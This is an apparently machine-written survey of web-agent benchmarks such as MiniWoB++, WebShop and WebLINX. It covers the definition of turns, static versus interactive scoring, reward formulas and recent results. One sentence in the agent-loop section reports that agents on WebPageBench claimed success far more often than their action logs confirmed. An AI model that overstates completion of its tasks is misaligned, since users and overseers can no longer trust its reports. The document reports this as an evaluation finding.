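# Multi-turn and single-turn benchmarks for web navigation agents

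## What a web navigation agent does, and what counts as a turn

A web navigation agent is a program that operates a web browser for a person. The person writes what they want in ordinary language, and the program, now usually built on a large language model, clicks, types and opens pages until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Such a program could take over the repetitive searching and form-filling that make up much of what people do on the web, and could help users who find certain sites hard to use, such as some people with impaired sight.

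Researchers test how well an agent works on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring. MiniWoB++, WebShop and WebArena give the agent a single instruction at the start. MiniWoB++ consists of short exercises on small synthetic pages, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and WebArena runs whole tasks on working copies of websites. In WebLINX and MT-Mind2Web, the instructions arrive over several messages. WebLINX contains recorded conversations in which one person directs another around real websites, and MT-Mind2Web turns existing written instructions into conversations.

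The division between "single-turn" and "multi-turn" tests is not clean, partly because the research literature uses "turn" for two different things. The conversational benchmarks also use websites that do not react to the agent, unlike the other benchmarks, and this difference is unrelated to conversation.

### The agent's loop

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) includes part of the log of an agent working on ServiceNow, a platform for company administration. The agent is instructed to open a module called "Expense Lines", filter the list of expenses, and delete duplicate entries. It starts on the home page and clicks a menu button numbered 79. The browser carries out the click and returns the page with the menu open, including a search box numbered 242. The agent types "Cost" into the box. The next version of the page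 shows a shorter menu with a link to "Expense Lines", numbered 1145, and the agent clicks it. After these three actions, the agent still has to filter the list and delete the duplicates.

Every web agent runs some version of this loop: read the page, choose an action, receive the next page. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, write it down formally. At time $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ on the basis of the user's instruction, its current observation $o_t$, and the record of earlier observations and actions. The website then passes from state $s_t$ to a new state

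$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ stands for the website's own code, and the agent observes the result. An observation is less than a state. The agent sees the open page, not the shop's database behind it.

Agents differ in how they "read" a page. A browser turns a page's HTML code into a tree of elements (buttons, links, blocks of text) called the Document Object Model, or DOM, which an agent can take in as text. The DOM is thorough, but Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that for some pages it exceeds a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The accessibility tree is a more compact description of the page, which *VisualWebArena* (2024) notes is suited to assistive technologies such as screen readers. It keeps the elements that matter for the page's content and gives each one's role, text and a few properties, but even this can exceed 100,000 tokens.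 An agent that handles images can also work from a screenshot, which shows details the trees miss, such as colours, pictures and whether one element covers another.

With either tree, a number in front of each element lets the agent specify its target exactly, so it chooses where to click by picking a number from a list. In WebArena, for example, an agent that sees the line "[1582] Add to Cart" can click that element with the command "click [1582]".

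Actions can fail. In one case from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an agent tried to click Google's search button while an auto-complete menu covered it. The click raised an error, and the software passed the error message to the agent with the next observation so it could try something else.

The loop ends when the agent issues a stop command, with an answer if the task called for one, or when it reaches its action limit. Zhou and colleagues allow 30 actions and stop an agent early if it repeats the same action more than three times on the same observation. An agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence that it completed the task. On the mock websites of *WebPageBench* (2026), which log every action, agents declared success far more often than the log confirmed it.

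### Two things called a turn

In the ServiceNow example, the user spoke once and the agent acted three times. Papers differ on whether this counts as one turn or three.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) call the method in *WebAgent-R1* "multi-turn reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with a reward for success. They train and test on WebArena tasks, in which the user speaks only once, to give the instruction, so the turns are the agent's exchanges with the website. Their example of a single-turn task is a mathematics problem, which a model answers in one response.

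*On the Multi-turn Instruction Following for Conversational Web Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MT-Mind2Web, distinguishes interaction with the environment from interaction with the user, and either can take many turns. Conversations in MT-Mind2Web average about five user messages, each followed by about three actions.

*WEBLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) defines a turn as one state of the browser together with one action, which may be a chat message. Its comparison table lists the average number of turns in various benchmarks, including 3.6 for MiniWoB++, 11.3 for WebShop and 43.0 for WebLINX itself. These figures count more than conversational exchanges. In a WebShop task, the shopper writes only one instruction, about 16 words long on average. A MiniWoB++ task likewise begins with one goal, such as forwarding Bob's message to Alice, and nobody adds to it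 afterwards.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) includes the same two figures, 3.6 and 11.3, in an earlier table under the heading "Avg. # Actions", and they are average numbers of actions. The table by Lù and colleagues is easy to misread but not wrong, and another of its columns correctly marks both benchmarks as having no dialogue.

The WebLINX average of 43.0 counts every entry in a recording, not just the conversation. Of about 100,500 entries, some 39,300 are chat messages from either side, or about 17 per recording. The rest are clicks, typing, scrolling, page loads and similar events.

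This report distinguishes steps from user turns. A *step* is one action by the agent, such as clicking, typing text or sending a chat message. A *user turn* is one message from the user together with everything the agent does before the next message. In a single-turn benchmark the user sends one message at the start, however many steps follow, while in a multi-turn benchmark the instructions arrive over several messages. A WebShop task has one user turn and about eleven steps, and a typical MT-Mind2Web conversation has about five user turns and perhaps fifteen steps.

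### Does the website respond to the agent?

The number of user messages does not show whether the website responds to the agent's actions, or whether the user does. A benchmark can have either property without the other.

An *interactive environment* is a website, real or copied, that changes in response to the agent's actions. A *static benchmark* has only recorded pages, so the agent predicts the next action but its choice doesn't affect the pages. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, similarly distinguishes cached pages, which support one action at a time, from interactive environments, where the agent can act, see what happened and adjust. Terminology varies here too. *WebRetriever* (2026) uses "offline" for WebShop and WebArena as well as recorded pages, because it contrasts them all with the live web.

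Suppose software records a person booking a flight. The person types a departure city, picks a date, and presses "Search". In static scoring, this recording yields three test items, one for each action.

For the first item, the model receives the instruction and the opening page and predicts an action. Suppose it picks the date first. The person typed the city first, so the prediction does not match and scores zero, and the page does not change. For the second item, the model receives the page as the person left it, with the city filled in, and a history that includes typing the city, which the model never chose to do. It correctly predicts the date. The third item shows both fields complete, and the model correctly predicts "Search". It scores two out of three, although its plan would very likely have worked on a real site.

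Suppose a second model first types the wrong city, so it also gets the first item wrong. The next item still follows the person's recorded path, with the right city in the box, and the model gets the other two items right. Its score is again two out of three, although on a real site it would have searched for flights from the wrong city.

The example follows the rule of Deng, Gu and colleagues, who evaluate each step on its own, supply the recorded history every time, and count a step as correct only if both the element and the operation match. In the notation above, the next state comes from the recording instead of from $T(s_t, a_t)$. BrowserGym, the software behind the ServiceNow example, goes further and presents WebLINX as 31,586 separate tasks, each limited to one step.

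Deng, Gu and colleagues warn that a task can have several valid paths and that their test fails an agent for leaving the recorded one. They give credit for equivalent elements on the same page, which helps with duplicate buttons but not with a different route. Lù and colleagues also acknowledge that static demonstrations do not allow a meaningful evaluation of alternative trajectories. Correcting the agent after every mistake has the opposite effect, favouring the agent, but nothing guarantees that the two effects cancel out.

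A *step-level score* measures how closely single predictions match the recording. There is no simple way to convert it into a *task success rate*, the share of tasks in which the agent reached the required result. Even within one static dataset, *Mind2Web*, the model with the highest step score got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar websites, but it got every step right in only 5.2% of the tasks.

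Researchers accept these defects because recordings are easy to reuse, give every model the same pages, and cover many sites. WebLINX draws on 155 real websites without requiring anyone to rebuild them.

In an interactive environment, the two flight-booking models would get different results. The first fills in the fields in an unusual order and gets its flights. The second gets a list of flights from the wrong city. If it detects the error, it can go back and correct the search. Otherwise, it may buy the wrong ticket. In the simulated shop of *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an agent can make this kind of correction by returning from an unsuitable product to the search page and trying other words.

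Some failures occur only when an agent's actions affect what happens next. In the paper that introduced MiniWoB++, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues found agents that ended the task by pressing "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, and agents that kept checking and unchecking the same box. Zhou and colleagues describe a GPT-4 agent that kept entering the search term "DMV area" until it ran out of steps, though the page showed that the search box already contained it. A static test cannot detect such a loop, because after each prediction the model is given the next page from the human demonstration. Actions can also cause problems later. Wei and colleagues note that an agent that logs out of an account loses access to the profile page it may need for a later task.

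Interactivity also lets a benchmark score the end result. If the agent's actions change the site, a program can check whether the order was placed or the post is on the right forum, regardless of the steps the agent took. This is called scoring by *functional correctness*. Testers have to restore the site between runs, because one agent's changes, such as a deleted post, would otherwise affect the next agent.

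### Does the user respond to the agent?

In WebLINX and MT-Mind2Web, the user sends several messages, but these are fixed before the agent does anything, so they can't depend on what it does. WebLINX takes the messages from a recorded conversation between two people. In MT-Mind2Web, annotators wrote them by splitting and rewording older instructions.

The difference is clear when a model asks the user a question. A sensible assistant asked to write an email might reply, "Who should receive this?" Lù and colleagues report that one of their trained models failed to ask follow-up questions of this kind. A model that does ask can earn credit for resembling the human assistant in the recording, but nobody answers it, and nothing it does later depends on an answer. If it asks a different reasonable question, the recorded conversation continues unchanged.

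Deng, Gu and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2023, noting that real users may want to change their requirements halfway and that an agent may need to confirm something before it acts. At the end of 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues wrote that all web agent benchmarks in the literature were still non-interactive on the user's side, although their own software includes a chat window. Making a benchmark interactive on the user's side requires a *simulated user*, a program (usually another language model) that plays the user and replies to the agent.

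The five benchmarks fall on the grid as follows.

| Benchmark | Messages from the user | Does the website respond? | Does the user respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | One | Yes | No |
| WebShop | One | Yes | No |
| WebArena | One | Yes | No |
| WebLINX | Several, from a recording | No | No |
| MT-Mind2Web | Several, written in advance | No | No |

The benchmarks marked "yes" in the third column vary widely. WebShop's entire site has four types of page, while WebArena includes a working forum and a working code-hosting service.

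The last column is "No" for all five benchmarks, so none of them can show whether an agent copes with a person who replies to it. The second and third columns show that the benchmarks with several messages are also the ones whose websites do not respond. If an agent does worse on WebLINX than on WebArena, the reason may be the conversation, but it may also be the scoring, because WebArena judges results and WebLINX checks for a match with a recording.

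## MiniWoB++: short tasks on small synthetic pages

MiniWoB++ is the oldest of the five benchmarks, and its pages are the smallest. It grew out of World of Bits (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a platform on which agents complete web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. The platform was built because simulated games had sped up research on reinforcement learning but lacked the realism of things people make for their own use. The platform came with MiniWoB, a collection of miniature tasks, 80 of them public. Liu and colleagues created MiniWoB++ in 2018 by adding harder tasks. The additions include tasks with more steps, instructions that use synonyms for the words on the page, and forms whose layout varies.

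Each task runs in a window of 160 by 210 pixels and usually has 10 to 50 page elements. Some tasks, such as closing a dialog box, need a single click. In others the agent picks a date from a calendar, drags shapes into a box, forwards an email or plays tic-tac-toe. The page's code generates a new instance for every attempt, with different names and targets. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of variants of the flight-booking task alone at over 1.9 billion, so an agent can't succeed by memorising answers.

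### From instruction to reward

In the task click-checkboxes, the agent might receive the instruction "Select fzzqo, NYYyS82 and click Submit." According to *Observation Space*, part of the Farama Foundation's current documentation for the suite, the agent also gets a screenshot, a list of the visible elements with a reference number for each, and "fields" that repeat the key parts of the instruction, which here would be the two labels and the name of the button.

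The agent clicks the box labelled "fzzqo", the box labelled "NYYyS82", and then "Submit", taking three steps in total. The page's code then checks which boxes are selected and ends the episode. The next instance may name four boxes, or its instruction may be "Select nothing and click Submit", which takes one click. Because the labels are random strings, the agent needs no world knowledge and only has to match text in the instruction to text on the page.

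The reward is zero until the episode ends, and then lies between −1 and 1. Most papers use only +1 for success and −1 for failure. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward*, the original scheme scales any positive reward by the time left on a timer. In the example in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, a correct click after two seconds earns about 0.8.

Some tasks also give partial credit. The rule in the Farama Foundation's *click-checkboxes* is one point for each correct checkbox, minus one for each incorrect one, averaged. Suppose a page has six boxes and the instruction names two, but the agent ticks only one of them before submitting. Five boxes are in the right state and one is not, so the reward is

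$$\frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Under the stricter rule the same attempt earns −1.

Liu and colleagues switched off partial credit to make tasks more consistent with one another. This also makes the results easier to read, since with only +1 and −1 the success rate is $(\bar{r}+1)/2$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Time scaling lowers the reward for a language model that takes several seconds to produce each action, even if every action is right.

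The choice still matters in current software. EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, counts any positive reward as success, so the half-finished form above passes if partial credit is on.

### Learning from ten demonstrations

Liu and colleagues kept 40 of the 80 original tasks. They excluded the rest because their agent could only click on elements and type strings taken from the instruction. Many of the excluded tasks also required specialised reasoning, such as solving algebra problems or finding the angle between two lines. For each of the 40 tasks, they paid crowd workers to record 10 demonstrations.

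A network trained to copy a few demonstrations and then improve by trial and error tends to overfit to those demonstrations. Without any demonstrations, it rarely finds a reward. For example, on a page with 30 elements, an agent that clicks at random has about one chance in 810,000 of getting four clicks right in a row.

*Workflow-guided exploration*, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, uses the demonstrations to narrow the search. It has three stages:

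1. For each recorded action, a program lists simple descriptions that fit it. A click on Bob's email could be "click an element near the text 'Bob'", which is too specific for other instances, or "click any block on the page", which is too broad. A *workflow* is a sequence of such descriptions, one per step.
2. An exploration program picks a workflow and, at each step, chooses at random among the actions that fit the description. If three elements fit at each of four steps, the chance of success is one in 81. The program gradually learns which descriptions lead to rewards.
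3. Successful attempts go into a store, and a neural network trains on them. The network, unlike the exploration program, takes account of what is on the page when it decides what to do.

On the new tasks, the network trained this way scored an average of 42 percentage points higher than the same network trained with imitation plus reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates on some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues examined closely.

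| Task | What it adds | Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Workflow-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| click-checkboxes | Up to 6 boxes | 98% | 100% |
| click-checkboxes-large | 5 to 12 boxes | 0% | 84% |
| click-checkboxes-soft | Synonyms of the labels | 51% | 94% |
| click-checkboxes-transfer | Training with 0 to 3 boxes only | 64% | 64% |
| email-inbox-nl | Varied wording | 28% | 93% |
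| social-media-all | Act on every matching post | 1% | 0% |

The premature "Submit" clicks noted earlier account for part of the large gap on click-checkboxes-large. The imitating network probably learned to click "Submit" too early because every demonstration includes that click, while the boxes to tick vary. More data helped, but on the hardest tasks the imitating network still earned a lower reward with 1,000 demonstrations than the workflow method did with 10.

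Neither method could solve the social-media-all task, which can take 12 steps. The exploration program never found a successful sequence for it, so the network had nothing useful to learn from.

The transfer task trains the agent on instructions with up to three boxes and tests it on instructions with more. The page and the skill stay the same, but the agent has to repeat the skill more often than in training. Workflow-guided exploration solved every test instance of ordinary click-checkboxes but only 64% in the transfer task, no better than imitation. Other tasks vary the language. In the Farama Foundation's *email-inbox-nl-turk*, test instructions use different sentence templates from the training ones. For example, one template gives "Bobine's email should be deleted from the inbox" and another gives "Delete all messages from Coletta". Both tasks test generalisation, but neither involves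 an unfamiliar website.

### Human-level scores in 2022

Shi and colleagues combined imitation and reinforcement learning in 2017, with poor results. Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind tried the same combination with roughly 400 times as much data. They collected over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks from 77 people, which took about 6,300 hours. They trained one agent on all the tasks at once, and its average score matched the human average.

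The amount of data was the main reason. With a thousandth of the data, about six hours, the agent did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Training one agent on all the tasks also used data more efficiently than training a separate agent for each, which suggests that the tasks require some of the same skills.

The agent had two important aids. The first was a short list of the strings it had to type. To book a flight, for example, it could choose the city's name from the list and enter it with one action instead of spelling it out. The list mattered less than one might expect, because when Humphreys and colleagues removed it, the agent learned to highlight text in the instruction and drag it into the form.

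Second, the agent read the DOM, and its performance fell by 75% when the DOM was removed. Removing the screenshot lowered performance much less, even on tasks with drawn shapes, because MiniWoB++ also describes the shapes in the DOM. Humphreys and colleagues point out that this would not hold for computer use in general.

Scores on individual tasks also differ widely, even though the averages are equal. After some training, people scored 0.88 on a task of deleting a file through a Unix terminal, and the agent scored 0. On a task with moving targets, the agent scored 0.88 and people scored 0.18, probably because of network delays. On social-media-all, the agent scored 0.75 and people scored 0.89.

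The 2022 agent's score of 0.99 on click-checkboxes-transfer is not directly comparable to the 64% from 2018. The 2022 agent had also trained on ordinary click-checkboxes, with up to six boxes, so it had already seen the larger numbers of boxes.

### Averages over different tasks

Humphreys and colleagues found it hard to compare their agent with earlier ones because most papers report only some of the tasks. They took the best published score for each task separately, but 16 of the 104 tasks had no published score.

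Their own results show how much task selection matters. The agent averages 1.00 on click-button, click-dialog, click-tab and click-test, but 0.36 on click-checkboxes-large, social-media-all, simon-says and terminal. A paper could report either figure as a "MiniWoB++ score". Researchers do have reasons to select tasks. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks their agent had no actions for. Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code of Action*, used 23 tasks, none with text entry. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) kept only four hard categories, because its base agent had already mastered many of the rest.

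The phrase "all tasks" is ambiguous because the Farama Foundation's *Environments List* includes original tasks, harder variants, easier versions for debugging, copies without animation, and tasks originally meant as a hidden test. Excluding the flight-search group and a few tasks that depend on waiting leaves 125 entries, the number that recent evaluations use. If those evaluations use the same 125 entries, the date-picking task counts four times, twice in an easier form.

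Step limits also differ. EvalScope allows 10 single-action steps by default, but according to Liu and colleagues, a perfect agent needs up to 13 steps on click-checkboxes-large and up to 12 on social-media-all. An agent that clicks one element at a time therefore cannot complete the longest instances of these tasks within the default limit.

### Recent scores and uses

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested a range of current models on 625 episodes covering 125 task types. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 74.7%. Gemini was not trained on the suite's own demonstrations and was tested on different tasks through different software, so its score is not evidence of a decline since 2022.

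The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 74.1%. The 0.6-point gap between the two Gemini models is well within chance over 625 episodes, although they are almost nine points apart on WebArena. Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights are freely available, got 70.9%. MiniWoB++ separates small models better, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 getting 61.1% and the 2-billion one 11.8%.

The suite is still not trivial, but researchers now use it mostly as a convenient place to test methods. Cherif and colleagues had a vision-language model write code that lists the sensible actions on a page, such as clicking one of the tabs. Early in training, a reinforcement learning agent restricted to those actions needed less than a tenth as much practice as an unrestricted agent. MiniWoB++ suits this kind of study because an agent can fail thousands of times without consequence.

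Other papers use MiniWoB++ to test one component of an agent. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) replaces some of a language model's written actions with a quick choice among page elements. On MiniWoB++, the quick method made about 30% of the decisions alone. Success rates were 53% to 55%, within 0.2 points of those of the unmodified agents. *ContractSkill* (2026) gives agents written procedures that they can repair after a failure, which raised one model's success rate on 20 tasks from 61.5% to 77.5%. The paper uses MiniWoB++ as the controlled counterpart to a test on more realistic sites, since the small pages remove much of the noise.

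*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* trains agents on lessons from their own mistakes. Their success rate on the paper's four hard categories rose from 42% to as much as 55%. The base agent succeeded only 24% of the time on social-media-all, the task on which both methods failed in 2018.

### Does the skill carry over to real sites?

*Explorer* (2025) makes a common criticism, that simulated sites like these fail to capture the complexity of the real web. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues trained agents on a copy of an Alaska Airlines search form, with over 200 elements and at least 11 actions in a typical attempt, and got good results. This shows that the training method worked on a bigger page, but not whether an agent trained only on MiniWoB++ could use the form.

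*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that agents trained on artificial sites did better when those sites were checked for faults, gaining 16.5 points on MiniWoB++ and 6.2 on WebArena-style tasks. The paper attributes the larger gain to MiniWoB++ being structurally closer to the training pages.

*Back to Basics* (2026) reports that practice on its own synthetic sites, called MiniWeb, raised an agent's success on single skills from 55.3% to 80.3%. But the same agent got worse on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, where its success on one site fell from 73.1% to 36.8%.

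An agent could also do well on MiniWoB++'s short tasks and still fail most long ones, even if their pages were equally simple. *Back to Basics* found that if an agent succeeds at a single skill with probability $p$, it succeeds at a chain of $n$ skills with probability close to $p^n$. At 80% per skill, that is about 33% for five skills and 11% for ten.

Training on synthetic pages can still be useful. *Fara-1.5* (2026) built replicas of four real sites, including GitHub and Allrecipes, to train a model that operates computers, and this training improved the model's results on the live versions. The replicas probably helped more than MiniWoB++ tasks do because they resemble real sites. A replica of GitHub has GitHub's menus and page structure, which a 160-by-210-pixel form lacks.

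Some skill does carry over in the opposite direction. When Lù and Reddy trained a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks from WebArena's sites, its MiniWoB score rose from 63.2% to 69.0%, although its training included no MiniWoB pages.

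## WebShop: buying a product that matches a description

Every task in WebShop is to buy a product. Yao and colleagues made the shop realistic in size by stocking it with 1.18 million fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food products copied from amazon.com. WebShop's pages use the text that sellers wrote for customers, including abbreviations and cluttered titles, whereas MiniWoB++ labels its checkboxes with random strings.

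Crowd workers wrote the 12,087 instructions. For each one, a worker saw a target product's title, category, attribute tags and buying options, and wrote a request that should lead an assistant to the product without giving away the whole title. Each instruction also has a price limit above the target's price. The target therefore always satisfies the request, and other products may too.

### Four types of page and two kinds of action

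The search page has a search box. The results page lists ten products at a time, up to 50 per search. Clicking a product opens its item page, which shows the price, the options (such as size and colour) and the "Buy" button. From there the agent can open item-detail pages with the description or a list of features.

The agent can either search, as in "search[red shoes]", or choose a button, as in "choose[Size 9]". It can search only from the search page, and on every other page it chooses from the available buttons. It never has to position a mouse pointer or fill in an address form. The attempt ends when it buys something.

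The human shoppers in the study used ordinary HTML pages in a browser, while the models used a "simple" mode that strips each page down to its text and buttons. Images matter little, because the instructions and the scoring both rely on text. When Yao and colleagues removed the images from one model's input, its average score fell only from 60.6 to 60.3 out of 100.

Finding the product takes some skill, because the search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query. If the agent pastes in the whole instruction, the target appears among the first ten results nearly a third of the time, but more than half the time it isn't among the 50 results. One human shopper wanted white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The first search led to an unsuitable product, so the shopper went back and typed "66 x 66 blackout shades", which is closer to how sellers write dimensions,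 and found a perfect match after eight steps. The best agent of 2022 searched once for the same shades, opened one product, bought it without choosing a size, and received a reward of 0.2.

### How the reward works

WebShop scores the purchase by functional correctness. Unlike most tests of this kind, it also gives partial credit:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + p}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

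Here $n$ counts what the user asked for and $m$ counts how much of it the agent got. The terms are as follows:

- $n_{\text{att}}$ is the number of attributes in the request, such as "waterproof", and $m_{\text{att}}$ is how many of them WebShop has on file for the purchased product.
- $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of options in the request, such as a colour or a size, and $m_{\text{opt}}$ is how many of them the agent selected.
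- $p$ is 1 if the price is within the user's limit, and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{type}}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward for buying the wrong type of product.

The fraction is the share of requirements that the purchase meets. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the user wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have "puffy soles" and cost less than 90 dollars. WebShop records two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole") and one option (the colour). With the price limit, that makes four requirements. Suppose the agent buys a waterproof black-and-blue sneaker for 80 dollars, but its sole isn't soft. The type is right, so the reward is

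$$1 \cdot \frac{1 + 1 + 1}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.75.$$

The type factor is there because very different products can share attributes. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a shopping benchmark, reuses this part of WebShop's code and describes the calculation. The factor is 1 if the product and the target have the same initial search query, similar categories or enough title keywords in common. Otherwise it is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 if the titles have very little in common, and to 0 if they have nothing in common. The formula printed in the WebShop paper is almost certainly a misprint, because it gives only half credit to products that match the target on title and category, and full credit to many that don't.

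### Task score and success rate

Yao and colleagues report two results for each agent. The *task score* is the average reward multiplied by 100. The *success rate* counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. The sneaker with the hard sole therefore contributes 75 points to the task score average but counts as a failure in the success rate.

An agent's task score can be much higher than its success rate. The simplest agent in the study pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It scored 45.6 but succeeded only 9.6% of the time. The best learned agent scored 62.4 and succeeded 28.7% of the time, and human experts scored 82.1 and succeeded 59.6% of the time. These figures come from 500 test instructions.

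Together, the two numbers show how bad the failures are. If $S$ is the task score and $R$ the success rate in percent, a failed attempt earns on average

$$\frac{S - R}{100 - R}.$$

This gives 0.40 for the simple rule, 0.47 for the best agent and 0.56 for the experts. A typical failure in 2022 was therefore a purchase that met only some of the requirements, which can be as useless as no purchase to a user who needs a particular size.

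The learned agent consists of two language models, both small by current standards. One writes search queries and the other picks buttons, and both first learned by imitating about 1,000 human shopping sessions. Reinforcement learning then trained the button-picking model further, which raised the task score from 59.9 to 62.4. The success rate slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%, a difference well within chance. The agent's average attempt also shrank from 9.4 steps to fewer than five, and it matched fewer of the requested options. Human experts averaged 11.3 steps, the figure that later papers list as WebShop's average length.

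To find out whether searching or choosing was harder, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that had access to the hidden reward and tried every product and option in the search results. With the plain instruction as its query, the program succeeded 85.4% of the time. The results therefore usually included a perfect purchase, but the agents picked the wrong product or the wrong options. People had the same problem to a lesser degree. The experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, while the program succeeded 87.8% of the time using the experts' own final queries.

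The human figure is a rough point of comparison, not an upper limit, because success rates for individual workers ranged from 10% to 69.5%. The less successful workers often bought the first product they opened.

### Hidden attributes and wrong scores

Some of the experts' purchases that were scored as failures were probably good ones. The attributes in the reward formula come from the product text, and shoppers never see the list. A program picked out distinctive two-word phrases in each product category, and Yao and colleagues reviewed the top 200 by hand and discarded unusable ones such as "oz ml". This left 670 attributes for the entire shop, with about three attached to each product.

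A product can therefore have a quality without being labeled with it. If a user wants something "lightweight" and the product page says "easy carry", the product gets no credit for being lightweight.

Yao and colleagues checked how much this matters by rescoring 200 human purchases by hand, accepting synonyms. The average workers' score rose only from 74.9 to 76.3, while the experts' score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. Experts probably gained more because a careful shopper is more likely to find a product that fits but is described in different words. The larger gap for experts also means that the automatic reward becomes less reliable as agents get better.

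The effect on success rates could be even larger, because one missed synonym turns a success into a failure. The experts' true success rate may be well above 59.6%, but Yao and colleagues don't report hand-checked success rates. The hand check was more likely to catch scores that were too low than too high, because its main change to the rules was to give credit for synonyms.

A follow-up paper, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, proposes a reward that recognises synonyms. This reward raises the experts' automatic score from 81.5 to 87.7, close to the 89.9 from hand scoring. The paper also surveyed 75 people about what the shop lacked. The most useful additions would be customer reviews, similar products and answers to common questions, which people use on real shopping sites.

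Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes in the instructions are too vague to help, such as "easy to use", while some options are so specific that they identify the product, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". An agent could find the product by searching for such an option name and ignore the rest of the request.

### The test on Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues also tested their agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training. They drew 100 instructions from the test set and scored every purchase by hand with the same formula. Each cell in the table gives the task score and then the success rate.

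| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: buy the first result | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People (experts on WebShop) | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The learned agents did about as well on the real sites as in the simulation. They took under 8 seconds per task on Amazon, while people took 815 seconds on average.

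The agents saw the real site only through a program that downloaded each page, extracted the title, price, options and other details, and rebuilt them as a WebShop page in simple mode. When an agent chose a button, the program worked out the matching web address. The program could only run searches and open products on the real site. Choosing options and pressing "Buy" happened inside the program, so the agents made no real purchases.

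The sample is also small. With 100 instructions, a measured success rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 34%. The learned agents' lead over the simple rule on Amazon, 25% or 27% against 19%, could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for their lead on eBay, 21% against 7%, or for the differences of 16 points or more in task score on both sites. Hand scoring may have been more generous than the automatic reward, which would make the results on the real sites look better relative to those on WebShop.

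eBay is the more informative of the two sites, because WebShop's products came from Amazon in the first place. eBay sells a different range, without some of the food products, and its search engine sometimes returned nothing for long queries. The results there are fairly good evidence that the agents' ability to search and compare products carries over to another catalogue and another search engine. They say little about whether an agent trained on WebShop could read an unfamiliar page layout, close a pop-up or get through a checkout, and nothing about tasks other than shopping. Testing those abilities takes an agent that works directly on live pages, as in the later benchmark Online-Mind2Web.

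### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent scores are far above the human experts' 59.6%. In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights, to a success rate of 85.2%. Without this training, the same model succeeds less than 10% of the time.

However, the 85.2% comes from an easier test. Chen and colleagues used a shop with 1,000 products, the default in the code Yao and colleagues released. A search that returns 50 products covers 5% of that shop, but only about one product in 24,000 in the full shop. The instructions also came from a program instead of crowd workers. The program probably repeats a product's labels word for word, whereas a crowd worker might write "good in rain weather" for "waterproof".

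Chen and colleagues evaluated the model on 128 attempts at a time, so a single result has a standard error of about three percentage points from chance alone. They also picked whichever of each model's last three saved versions had the highest success rate in this same evaluation, which raises the result slightly.

The original test, with 500 human-written instructions and the full catalogue, now seems rare. *AgentBench* (2023) still used 500 human instructions and about a million products. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) and *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) each tested on 128 tasks. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used 500 tasks but only 1,000 products, and allowed 30 steps where Chen and colleagues allowed 15. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) used 100,000 products and 1,021 human-written instructions.

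WebShop's original code draws prices and price limits at random when it starts, so the same purchase could be within the limit in one run and over it in the next. *Repairs for Whom?* fixes the random draw, while *ExpeL* (2023) replaced it with average values and also showed ten products per page instead of three.

These differences can outweigh the improvements that papers report. Many papers use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports a success rate of 66.1%, *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.9%, and Chen and colleagues quote 75.0%. The highest and lowest figures differ by about nine points for the same model and nominally the same method.

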